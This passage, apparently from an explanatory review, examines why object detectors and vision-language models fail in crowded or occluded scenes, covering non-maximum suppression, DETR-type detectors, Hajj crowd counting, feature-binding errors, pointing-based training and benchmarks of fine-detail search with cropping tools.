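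Raising the NMS threshold can keep the boxes for both workers, but it also keeps more of the duplicate boxes that the network produces around each worker. At a threshold of 0.6, NMS keeps both workers' boxes when they are 30 pixels apart, since their IoU is 0.54. A duplicate 30 pixels from the correct box has the same IoU with it, so NMS keeps that too, and it counts as a false alarm. At 0.7, NMS keeps even a duplicate 20 pixels away, whose IoU is 0.67. NMS uses only the positions and scores of the boxes, so it can't distinguish a second worker from a duplicate at the same distance.

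Chu and colleagues tested six thresholds on CrowdHuman with the same detector:

| NMS threshold | Average precision (higher is better) | Log-average miss rate (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 72.3% | 48.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.7% | 44.6% |
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 42.9% |
| 0.6 | 88.1% | 45.4% |
| 0.7 | 87.1% | 56.5% |
| 0.8 | 82.8% | 68.5% |

Raising the overlap threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 recovers enough real people to increase average precision, but the added false alarms worsen the miss rate, which is measured at no more than one false alarm per image. At 0.8, there are enough duplicates to make both scores worse. Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, raised average precision to 88.2% and left the miss rate at 42.9%.

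Chu and colleagues' own solution lets each template return up to two people, so a template between the two workers can return both. During training, the software tries both ways of pairing the two predictions with the two real workers and uses the pairing with the smaller error. NMS works as usual, except that it can't delete a box for overlapping another box from the same template.

Predicting two people per template raised average precision from 85.8% to 87.4%. Also changing the deletion rule raised it to 90.3% and lowered the miss rate slightly, to 42.2%. The second change produced the larger gain and altered only which boxes NMS could delete, which is good evidence that suppression was a cause of the misses.

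The paper reports that recall of crowded people rose from 54.4% to 63.3%, but its counts (13,505 and 15,530 out of 20,816) give 64.9% and 74.6%. The counts are probably more reliable, and the gain is about nine or ten points either way. On CityPersons, the detector found 96 of 108 crowded pedestrians, up from 64. Recall of people outside crowds rose only about one point on each dataset.

About a quarter of the crowded people in CrowdHuman were still missing after the change. Zhao and colleagues' newer method also varies the NMS threshold across the image, using a predicted map of crowd density. If the map is right, this allows more overlap in crowds without letting duplicates through elsewhere.

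### Detectors that don't need suppression

The 2020 detector DETR and its successors avoid the problem by learning not to produce duplicates. The network starts with a fixed set of queries, each of which can return one object or nothing. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with a different query's box, choosing the set of pairs with the lowest total error. If three queries return good boxes around the left worker, only one is matched to him, and the other two count as wrong because they should have returned nothing.

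The queries also exchange information through several stages of the network, so the network can learn to reject one query's box when another query has a better box for the same object. No later step deletes boxes because they overlap, so two workers 30 pixels apart, or even 10, can both appear in the output.

Early DETR-type detectors did badly in crowds, though they should have been ideal for them. On CrowdHuman, Lin and colleagues measured a log-average miss rate of 80.6% for the original DETR, 54.0% for the improved Deformable DETR, and 50.4% for Faster R-CNN. The original DETR also took 224 GPU-days to train, compared with less than one for Faster R-CNN, partly because matching time grows with the cube of the number of people.

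They traced part of the failure to the queries' starting positions. Deformable DETR spread 400 queries evenly over the image, but people clustered in a corner or along a line. Too few queries started near the cluster, and the distant ones had little basis for deciding which query should detect which person. Some people got more than three queries and others got none. Raising the number of queries to 1,000 reduced the miss rate from 54.0% to 49.4%.

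The other failure was again that the detector mixed features from different people. Each query draws on information from a set of points in the image. On average, 34.9% of these points lay outside the box of the person matched to the query, and 69.7% of those stray points lay inside a neighbour's box, which amounts to roughly a quarter of all the points. When Lin and colleagues forced the points to spread evenly inside the predicted box in the last three stages, the miss rate fell to 47.0%, even with only 400 queries.

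With both changes and a longer training run, the miss rate was 45.6%, better than Faster R-CNN in the same paper. Comparisons between papers are less reliable, because differences in training alone can affect the miss rate more than a new design does. Chu and colleagues' Faster R-CNN baseline had a miss rate of 42.9% on the same images, and their own method, with a step added to refine the predictions, reached 41.4%.

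In 2020, Lin and colleagues reached 47.7% on heavily occluded pedestrians in CityPersons, compared with 49.3% to 56.9% for five earlier detectors. This shouldn't be read as the current best result, but it shows that a detector without any suppression step can still do poorly when most of the useful evidence is hidden.

### Small detectors in 2026

Cameras on sites and vehicles often run small detectors, because the computer beside them has limited power. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DensePed-Lite*, a team led by a different Wang, compared recent small models with older and larger ones. The table gives a selection, with the computation per image in billions of operations:

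| Detector | Recall, CrowdHuman | Recall, CityPersons | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 68.0% | 51.4% | 251.4 |
| YOLOv11n | 67.8% | 51.3% | 6.3 |
| YOLO26n | 67.1% | 49.6% | 5.4 |
| D-FINE-N (DETR type) | 68.2% | 52.1% | 7.0 |
| RT-DETR-R18 (DETR type) | 70.4% | 53.4% | 56.9 |
| DensePed-Lite | 71.3% | 52.9% | 5.5 |
| YOLOv11s | 71.9% | 54.1% | 21.3 |

The newest small detectors find about as many people as Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design, with a small fraction of the computation, so most of the progress in this class has been in efficiency. D-FINE-N has the advantages of the DETR approach but finds less than one percentage point more people than YOLOv11n on either dataset, so changing the architecture alone doesn't guarantee a large gain in detection.

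All seven detectors have lower recall on CityPersons than on CrowdHuman, even though CrowdHuman has over three times as many people per image. A likely reason is that the tests used images of 640 × 640 pixels, which leaves distant pedestrians in wide street photographs only a few pixels tall. Going by these results, a sparse street with people far away can be harder for detectors than a dense crowd near the camera.

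DensePed-Lite addresses confident scores on badly placed boxes. If only a worker's head is visible, the network may detect a person with high confidence but locate the body's edges with low confidence. Ordinary NMS ranks boxes only by confidence that they contain a person, so it can keep a badly placed box and delete a better one. DensePed-Lite predicts a range of possible positions for the edges of each box and subtracts a penalty from the score when the range is wide.

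On CityPersons, this change alone raised AP50 from 59.6% to 61.3%. Two further changes to how the network combines features raised it to 62.1%. On CrowdHuman, the full model improved recall from 67.8% to 71.3% and precision from 83.8% to 85.8%. Lowering the confidence threshold would normally raise recall but lower precision, so the gain probably comes from better predictions.

### Counting pilgrims at the Hajj

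Much denser crowds produce much larger losses. AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026), in *HAJJv2-CrowdCount*, tested three models on video of the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, without training any of them on such footage. YOLO-World draws a box around each person, SAM3Count outlines each person's visible area, and APGCC marks each head with a point. The main results cover 148 frames from eight videos and give the mean absolute error, the average difference between the model's count and the human count:

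| People in the frame | YOLO-World | SAM3Count | APGCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 100 | 30.3 | 16.4 | 135.8 |
| 100 to 300 | 100.2 | 62.1 | 184.3 |
| 300 to 1,000 | 304.8 | 308.1 | 114.9 |

YOLO-World's error grows tenfold from the top row to the bottom. The crowds grow too, which would increase the error even if the detector always missed the same share of people. But the relative error also rises, most clearly in the densest frames. In the sparse frames, an error of 30 is roughly a third to a half of the people present. In the middle band, the error could be anywhere from a third of the people to nearly everyone. Most of the videos have no more than about 330 people per frame, so an error of 305 in the dense band probably means that YOLO-World missed over 90% of the people. On a ninth video, with about 1,700 people per frame, the error was 1,699.

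The counts from YOLO-World and SAM3Count even tended to fall as the true number rose, with correlations of −0.64 and −0.89. Boxes failed to appear around hidden bodies, and SAM3Count merged neighbouring pilgrims into one outline. The pilgrims' near-identical white clothing made this worse by removing the contrast between them. A safety officer watching either count could think a corridor was emptying while it was filling up.

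APGCC did best in dense frames because heads often remain visible from above when bodies don't. Part of its advantage may be accidental, though. Overall, it counted about twice as many people as were present, and a count that is too high for a sparse frame can be close to correct for a dense one. On the video with 1,700 people, its average error was 392, an undercount but far better than missing almost everyone.

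Annotators left people out of the true counts if they were heavily hidden or too distant to make out, so YOLO-World and SAM3Count missed a larger share of the actual crowd than these figures imply. In three of the nine videos, annotators started from a detector's output and added what it had missed, which could make the human counts agree too closely with a detector's.

The study also can't separate the effect of density from other differences between the videos, such as camera angle, which was often steep. Frames taken a second apart show much the same people, so the eight videos are closer to eight independent tests than to 148.

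### A helmet study that found almost no loss

Do and Pham report a very different result for building sites. They trained YOLOv8 to find workers with and without helmets and tested it on 500 images. It correctly identified workers without helmets 99.8% of the time in images with fewer than 10 people, 99.5% with 10 to 20, and 99% with more than 20. The largest group had 30 people. The paper appeared online in October 2026, but the journal had accepted it in June 2025.

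If the result is sound, having 30 people in a picture need not seriously reduce accuracy. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 500 images, or how many workers without helmets, fell into each group, so the figure for the busiest scenes could come from a small sample. The overall results are also lower, with precision and recall both at 0.93 on the main test data, and about 15% of the images in the full collection were selfies, which should be easy. A detector that misses 7% of its targets on the main test data is unlikely to miss only 1% in crowded scenes, unless those scenes were unusually clear or were scored differently.

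The scoring was certainly lenient in another of their tests. They ran the detector on a 250-frame video, and the published code counts a frame as correct if the detector draws at least one box of any kind. The detector scored 250 out of 250. The output shows four helmets per frame, and a detector that found each helmet only 60% of the time, independently, would still find at least one in 97% of frames. The paper doesn't specify whether the density test used the same rule.

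The result could still be partly right, because helmets overlap much less than bodies. If two workers' body boxes are offset by 30 pixels, NMS removes one of them. But if their helmets are 30 pixels wide, the helmet boxes only touch, so NMS keeps both. Helmets are also at the top of the body, where a raised camera can usually see them, as it can pilgrims' heads. Do and Pham found that accuracy was best for workers near the camera and the centre of the image, and they didn't test groups of more than 30.

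## Why do vision-language models confuse objects when a scene holds many?

A VLM can misdescribe objects that are clearly visible and well separated. Suppose the workshop contains a red fuel can and a blue water drum, and the model reports a blue can and a red drum. It has recognised both colours and both shapes but paired them wrongly, which is called a binding error. The binding problem is the question of how a system that processes several objects at once keeps track of which features belong together.

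### Shared codes and separate codes

A neural network uses lists of numbers, or codes, to represent what it recognises. It can combine a code for "red" with a code for "circle" to represent a red circle, and reuse the "red" code for every other red object. If the network then adds up the codes for everything in the picture, a red circle and a blue square give the same total as a blue circle and a red square, because both are red + circle + blue + square. The network then can't tell the two pictures apart.

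If each combination had its own code, the two totals would differ, because one would be "red circle" + "blue square" and the other "blue circle" + "red square". But separate codes are far more numerous. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 shared codes or 64 separate ones, and adding eight materials raises the numbers to 24 and 512. Separate codes also generalise badly. A network with shared codes can learn "leaking" from photographs of pipes and "battery" from photographs of intact batteries, then combine the two codes the first time it sees a leaking battery. With separate codes, it would have to learn leaking batteries from scratch.

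Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, suggest that, for this reason, training on huge, varied image collections pushes VLMs towards shared codes. They also argue that binding errors are a sign of shared codes, because a model with a separate code for every combination would have no pairings to get wrong.

The encoder in a real VLM keeps a separate list of numbers for each image patch rather than adding them up across the whole picture. But the language model draws on many patches at once when it generates the next word, and features from different objects can mix at that step.

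Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a mid-sized open model with about 8 billion parameters, uses shared or separate codes. They showed it images of single letters in four colours and four shapes, at 81 positions each, and measured how similar its codes were for each pair of the 16 combinations. If the codes are shared, the code for a red L should be partly similar to the code for a red T, whereas if they are separate, it should differ from the code for a red T as much as from the code for a blue H. The measured similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared codes and 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes.

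The model's score of 0.63 against the separate pattern is not evidence that it partly uses separate codes. The two ideal patterns resemble each other because both give the highest similarity when a combination is compared with itself. If one shared feature counts as half similarity, a network with purely shared codes would also score 0.63. The fit was looser in two other open models, at 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma 3.

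### Is it the number of objects or their similarity?

People also make binding errors, mainly when they have to answer too quickly to attend to objects one at a time. Campbell and colleagues ran an early systematic test of whether VLMs have the same limitation. They mainly tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which were among the strongest models of 2024.

In a search task, the models had to detect whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, all four models made no errors, however many objects there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. This contrast is weak evidence for a binding problem, because the signal detection baseline also predicts that extra objects reduce accuracy much more in hard searches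 than in easy ones.

The counting task used images of 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to five objects and dropped sharply from six onward. If the model's errors on each object were independent, accuracy would fall more gradually. A model that handled each object correctly 95% of the time would count five objects correctly in 77% of images and six in 74%. Four image generators asked to draw a stated number of animals or foods had a similar limit.

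Campbell and colleagues also varied how alike the objects were. With the same number of objects, the models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. They fell in between when only colour or only shape varied. The number of objects alone therefore can't explain the difference. Interference can, because objects that share features compete for the same codes.

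However, mixing up colours and shapes can't cause a wrong count when every object is a red circle, because pairing one object's red with another's circle still gives a red circle. The model has to keep track of which circle is where, so this result concerns how it binds objects to locations. The instructions also asked the models to describe each object before giving the total. Keeping one's place is easier in a list of differently named objects, so part of the advantage may have come from these written descriptions.

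Campbell and colleagues tested colours and shapes more directly with a scene description task. They counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A red can, a red cylinder and a grey cylinder form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a grey can. The images contained 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional objects. The models made more errors in images with more triplets and in images with more objects, so the similarity of objects and their number both seem to matter.

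Splitting the scene into separate images also helped. GPT-4v named all the features of three pairs of objects correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs were in one image, and in every trial when each pair had its own image. The same change raised GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the relations within pairs from 88% to 98%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 named all the features correctly either way.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, measured how much similarity between objects reduces the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier open model. The model saw a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and had to describe the missing one. The last column gives the result of a repair to the model's internal signals, which the next part explains.

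| Objects in the grid | Varied objects | Similar objects | Similar objects, after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

In the smaller grid, the similar objects were all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, while each varied object had its own colour and shape. The larger grid used only nine colours and nine shapes, so some of its varied objects had to share features. The 20-point drop from 9 to 16 varied objects is therefore not due to the number of objects alone.

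### Where the pairing goes wrong

The encoder could lose the pairings before the language model receives them, or the language model could fail to use them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, a team led by a different Huang, developed a way to measure the first possibility. They define binding information as

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O lists which combinations of features are present and Z is the model's internal representation. H(O) is the uncertainty about O in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. The difference is how much the representation reveals about the objects.

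The test images contained 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. Knowing which colours and shapes were present removed only 7.0 of the 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which objects an image contained. The remaining 32.9 bits correspond to about eight billion possible sets of objects that share those colours and shapes.

Huang and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to read the objects from the output of DINOv2-Large, a widely used image encoder. A probe recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the single token that summarises the image, and 92.2% from the full set of patch tokens. VLMs usually pass the full set to the language model, so an encoder like this one would provide most of the pairings, even with 18 objects. But a probe can find information that the language model never uses.

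In a separate test with three-dimensional objects, Huang and colleagues lowered the camera so that the objects hid one another more. This occlusion reduced the share of binding information that a probe could recover, beyond the features themselves, from 58.7% to 45.0%. The test used the summary token and an average of the patch tokens, so the loss might be smaller with each patch token included separately.

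*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also locates the failure after the encoder. When a VLM trained on images of at most 49 objects was shown images of up to 120, a simple probe could still read the correct number from the visual output, but the language model gave the wrong number. This challenges the idea that VLMs miscount because they can't separate the objects visually, and is compatible with interference later, when the language model retrieves information about each object.

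Assouel and colleagues traced that stage in Qwen2-VL-7B. Middle layers first compute the position of the object that the caption hasn't yet described. Later layers use that position to fetch the colour and shape from the patches there. To test this, the team swapped the position signals of two objects in images of four objects. When they did this in the layers that fetch features, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time.

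The position signals were weaker when objects shared features. Assouel and colleagues replaced the weak signals with average signals for the same positions, taken from varied scenes. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy (last column of the table), so weak position signals are one cause of the errors. It is still unknown why similar objects weaken them.

Haputhanthri and colleagues found a related problem in the newer Qwen model. Language models use attention heads, small units that weight each token by how much the next word should depend on it. The researchers asked the model to find one target among 49 other objects. A third of these shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape, and a third shared neither. The heads gave more weight to objects that shared a feature with the target than to those that didn't, so patches from the wrong objects contributed to the answer.

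### Training a model to point

People can avoid such interference by looking at one object at a time. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* that VLMs largely lack this ability, because they reason step by step in text but don't examine the image step by step. In one of their experiments, people and models counted up to eight irregular shapes. When neighbouring shapes overlapped by 60% to 80%, people took longer and made slightly more errors, but the models' accuracy fell substantially. Giving each overlapping shape its own colour helped the models. Budny and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a model can keep track of objects in text if each has a distinct name. But different colours also make the borders between shapes easier to see, which could explain the improvement instead.

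One way to make a VLM work through an image in steps is to have it point, writing the coordinates of each object in turn before it answers. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo-7B, an open VLM already trained to do this. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the matching object, although its training had not directly rewarded this. The attention matched the object most closely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates. They traced this effect to a small group of "search heads" in that layer.

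The replacements also showed that the model keeps a record of its progress. When the researchers moved its attention ahead to a later object, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they moved its attention back to an object it had already counted, the model didn't start counting again from that point. Qwen2.5-VL also had search heads. Blocking only a few of them from the image greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking randomly chosen heads made little difference.

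The team then trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another to point to each object and describe it before answering. For the search task, both trained on 2,000 scenes of 50 objects with at most one target, and both became nearly perfect at finding a single target. The test scenes used new combinations of colour and shape. Some contained up to 50 targets, which should make it easier to find at least one. Only the pointing version did well on these scenes, which suggests that the direct version had learned a shortcut instead of learning to search. After it was trained to point, the model gave more attention to the target and much less to the distractors.

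In the counting task, the training scenes contained 6 to 10 objects and the test scenes 11 to 15. The pointing version still did well, but the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for the larger counts. That figure probably exaggerates the difference in how well the two versions perceived the scenes, because the direct version was trained only on answers from 6 to 10 and may have learned never to give a higher one.

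An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to find a "2" among "5"s, or the reverse, and to name the quarter of the image that contained it. Training on images with up to 49 distractors also improved its performance on images with 50 to 99. The model answered directly in both cases, choosing from the same four quarters. The gain carried over to finding a T among Ls, but not to a search in which only the combination of colour and shape identified the target. This kind of search depends most on binding colours to shapes.

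Other versions of the training help explain why pointing works. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one model to write dots in place of the coordinates, which gave it just as many steps but no locations. They trained another to describe each object before giving its coordinates. Neither did as well as the model that wrote each object's coordinates immediately before its description. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen2-VL computes an object's position before it retrieves the object's features.

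Most of this evidence comes from simple coloured shapes and open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On real photographs, the pointing version again generalised better to larger counts, but both versions did poorly even on the counts they had trained on.

Pointing also helps less when a model hasn't learned to do it accurately. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) let nine VLMs place numbered tags on an image and then look at the result, without any extra training. Only two models showed a statistically clear gain on any of the three image sets. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 65.6% to 78.9% on photographs of 2 to 10 objects, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 36% to 50% on drawings of dots. GPT-5 mini fell from 48% to 18% on the dots. Its tags typically missed the centre of the object by 4% of the image's shorter side, compared with 0.16% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

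### Do newer models already search one object at a time?

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, which could give them a form of serial search without special training. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested this in June 2026 by asking models whether an image contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The table gives the accuracy with 32 letters, from 50 images per model, where guessing would give 50%:

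| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

The stronger models had almost no trouble with a search on which GPT-4o did no better than guessing, at least for simple letters on a white background. Wick also counted the tokens in the intermediate text as a rough equivalent of human search time. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each letter added to the display, but the number of tokens barely changed if the target was the only red letter.

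This looks like serial search, but a further comparison gives mixed results. Someone who checks objects one by one can stop once they find the target, but must check them all to be sure it's absent. Each extra object should therefore add more work when the target is absent. In the human data, it added 2.8 times as much. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern in the colour task, using 2.9 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 5.0 when it was present. Wick concludes that the model wasn't checking every item. However, when the model had to find a black T among black Ls, it followed the human pattern, using 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present. GPT-5.5 may search item by item only when colour can't narrow down the candidates.

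Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens on the black letters, however many there were, and answered correctly every time. A model can therefore do well on these displays without any visible step-by-step reasoning. But when Claude had to confirm that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one, it was right on only 51 of 100 images. GPT-5.5 got all 100 right but used far more tokens than it did on the reverse task.

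The limit of about five objects that Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 no longer applies to all VLMs. In October 2026, Jia and colleagues measured how many identical black dots each model could count with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 150, even though identical objects should cause the most interference. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 20, and the other six models were still between 3 and 7. Some of these estimates are imprecise, such as the one for Grok 4.20, which scored lowest but has a range of 3 to 20.

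Hidden reasoning explains part of the difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used about 480 reasoning tokens per image, and more than 3,000 for images of 150 dots. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5 mini's limit fell from 7 dots to 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 7 to 4. But Grok 4.20 typically used almost 1,900 tokens and still had the lowest limit, so the amount of reasoning matters less than how the model uses it.

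Jia and colleagues saw this in Gemini 3.7 Flash's step-by-step answers for images of 80 or more dots. In six of 30 answers, the model counted row by row, and all six totals were exact. In the other 24, it estimated the number in each region and added the estimates, and only eight totals were exact. Even the two strongest models did far worse on photographs crowded with objects than on the dots.

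## How well do multimodal models see in dense and partly hidden scenes?

VLMs, also called multimodal models, usually shrink a large photograph before encoding it. This may erase small details that the model needs to answer correctly, a problem that doesn't arise with large dots on a plain background.

### How small details get lost

Suppose a 4K photograph of the workshop (3,840 × 2,160 pixels) includes a 90 × 90 pixel warning label on the solvent can. The label covers about 0.1% of the image. If the software squeezes the photograph into the 896 × 896 pixels that Gemma 3 takes, the label shrinks to 21 × 37 pixels, and a letter that was 12 pixels wide is now less than 3 pixels wide. Each token represents a 56 × 56 pixel area. The label takes up a quarter of that area, and the rest shows the can and whatever is beside it.

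Cropping can recover the label. If the software first cuts out a 960 × 540 pixel region around the can and resizes it to 896 × 896, the label measures 84 × 149 pixels and covers the area of four tokens, 16 times as much as before. But the crop shows only a sixteenth of the photograph, so the model must first locate the right region.

Some models reduce the loss by cutting the image into tiles and encoding each one separately. *VisualOverload* (Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the open model InternVL3 uses at most 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, plus a thumbnail of the whole image. The tiles hold about 2.4 million pixels in total, and a 4K photograph has 8.3 million, so InternVL3 still discards about 70% of the photograph's pixels.

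The team gave InternVL3 the same images at five resolutions, from 640 × 480 pixels to 4K. Higher resolution greatly improved text reading but barely helped with questions about the whole scene. On most other tasks, accuracy levelled off above 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, close to the model's limit. The limit is a likely cause, but accuracy would also level off if the questions didn't need finer detail. Raising the limit to 40 tiles would have shown which explanation was right, but even the 8-billion-parameter version would have needed eight large graphics processors instead of one, and the team didn't have them.

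Higher image resolution doesn't make up for a weaker model. VILA HD 4K, a model designed for high-resolution images, scored 48.5% on the team's questions, while InternVL3, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 63.9%.

### Questions about crowded paintings

Gavrikov and colleagues built the VisualOverload benchmark from scans of 150 paintings crowded with figures and subplots. Six annotators wrote its 2,720 questions, which need no expert knowledge. The team tested 37 vision-language models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, had the highest overall score at 69.5%, compared with 16% for random guessing.

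| Task | Questions | o3 | Best of the 37 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole scene (such as day or night) | 1,388 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Reasoning | 356 | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| Activities | 150 | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Colours of objects | 149 | 69.8% | 80.5% |
| Reading text | 118 | 61.0% | 72.9% |
| Counting | 559 | 36.7% | 41.7% |

The overall score depends heavily on this mix, because just over half of the questions are about the whole scene. Counting was the weakest task by far. Models were mostly right when there were few objects and increasingly wrong as the number rose, usually because they counted too few. Some replied that there were too many to count. Part of their success with small numbers may have come from guessing, since three models that weren't given the paintings got 9% to 18% of the counting questions right.

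The benchmark's most quoted figure is o3's 19.6% on the "hard" questions, but the low score is partly a result of how those questions were chosen. Gavrikov and colleagues called a question hard if no more than 20% of the 37 models answered it correctly. The average score on these questions therefore couldn't exceed 20%, however simple the paintings were, and it was about 7%. A single model could still have scored 100%, because up to seven models could be right on each question. The 19.6% shows that o3 failed on most of the questions that most models got wrong, but it doesn't measure accuracy in the most crowded scenes.

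This selection clearly affected the scores of InternVL3 38B, the strongest open model in the test. It scored 7.2% on the hard questions with the paintings and 8.1% without them. Asking it to reason step by step doubled its score on the hard questions, to 14.4%, but lowered its overall score from 67.6% to 65.5%.

VisualOverload also has no sparse scenes for comparison, because the team picked all 150 paintings for their dense detail. To measure the effect of crowding, they would have needed similar questions about paintings with few figures. They had another VLM rank the paintings by visual complexity, but used the ranking to describe the collection, not to compare accuracy.

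The style of the paintings could also have lowered the scores. Gavrikov and colleagues argue against this, noting that three very different models scored well above chance on most of the paintings. That result rules out a complete failure to understand paintings, but the style could still have lowered the scores moderately.

### Searching for one small detail

*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill on real images. Its 300 questions cover street views, shelves, bookcases, scanned documents and maps. Each answer depends on one small detail, such as the text on a distant shop sign or the colour of one person's clothes in a crowd. In half of the questions, the detail occupies less than 0.1% of the image, smaller than the label in the workshop example. According to automatic counts, the average image contains 123 objects of 25 kinds.

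Nine models answered each question from a single view of the whole image, and then again with a tool that let them crop and enlarge any region as often as they liked, up to 100 times. The table shows six of them, with the share of runs in which at least one crop contained the whole target:

| Model | Accuracy, single view | Accuracy, with crops | Crops per question | Target in a crop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
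| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 56.0% | 3.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1% | 48.0% | 3.9 | 67.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 17.9% | 31.8% | 4.8 | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 31.2% | 11.1 | 77.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.8% | 19.3% | 6.6 | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 11.4% | 1.6 | 20.3% |

No model exceeded 18% accuracy from a single view. The scores are low partly because Chen and colleagues only accepted questions whose answers weren't visible at a glance. The gain from cropping is more informative because the questions and images stay the same.

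People found the questions hard too. Three annotators answered each question independently. They could zoom in freely and took just over three minutes per question on average. Their majority vote was right on 63.0% of questions, and at least one annotator was right on 74.7%.

The model scores may be slightly too high. When an answer didn't match the reference exactly, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether it meant the same thing. Human reviewers checked 1,800 of these judgments and found 61 wrong answers marked as right, but only three right answers marked as wrong. Their corrections lowered the score of one Gemini 3.1 Pro run from 55.3% to 52.3%.

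### Did the models use what they cropped?

A model with a cropping tool could score well without learning anything from its crops. It might work out the answer from the wording of the question or from the first view of the whole image. To test this, Chen and colleagues let the models crop as usual but replaced every returned crop with a black image of the same size. They ran the same control on two older tests of fine detail, HR-Bench and V* Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results were:

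| Test | Question only, no image | Whole image and black crops | Whole image and real crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisualNeedle | 7.7% | 12.0% | 56.0% |
| HR-Bench | 47.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| V* Bench | 46.1% | 84.3% | 97.4% |

On V* Bench, the model got nearly half of the questions right without any image. With the whole image, it scored 84%, so real crops could add only 13 points. Some other models relied on their crops even less. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 84% on HR-Bench with black crops and 86% with real ones. A score above 90% on these older tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can search a dense scene. But on VisualNeedle, replacing real crops with black ones removed almost all of the benefit of cropping.

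The black images could have confused the models, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 12.0% with black crops, slightly below its 16.3% with a single view and no tool. Chen and colleagues therefore tried other replacements. Blurred crops, which kept the rough content but not the detail, gave 14.0%. Crops from random places gave 25.7%, but accuracy fell to 13.3% when the team excluded the target from them. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. The gain therefore came from seeing the target in sharp detail, not from cropping itself.

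### Why more crops didn't always help

GPT-5.4 made three times as many crops as Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored 25 points lower. In the runs where a crop contained the whole target, both models found it about equally quickly, GPT-5.4 after 2.2 crops on average and Gemini after 1.9. GPT-5.4 then made almost ten more crops, while Gemini made about two.

GPT-5.4 had the target in a crop in 77.0% of runs but answered correctly in only 31.2%. Even if all its correct answers came from runs with the target in a crop, it answered wrongly with the target in a crop in at least 45.8% of runs. The same calculation gives at least 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these crops may have been too wide to help, since a crop covering a quarter of the image counts as containing the target even if the detail is too small to read.

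Other models failed earlier. Doubao-Seed-1.8 captured the target in a crop in only about a third of runs, and its accuracy was slightly lower than that. Qwen3-VL usually stopped after one or two crops.

Cropping can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. With the cropping tool, GPT-5.4 corrected 75 of its single-view answers but changed 20 from right to wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 129 and changed 15 from right to wrong. In single runs, adding tools for sharpening, edge detection and drawing on the image lowered the scores of all three models tested by 2 to 7 points.

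Two smaller models trained specifically to search images also did badly. When they could crop, DeepEyes fell from 9.0% to 7.7% and ACTIVE-o3 rose from 6.0% to 8.3%.

### Guiding the zoom

If a model tends to focus on the wrong part of an image, a separate program can choose the regions for it. Li and Peng (2026), in *BVS*, describe two weaknesses of earlier programs. Some search the image from scratch, which can take more than ten rounds of questions to the model. Others go straight to the region where the model's attention is strongest, and can't recover if that region is wrong.

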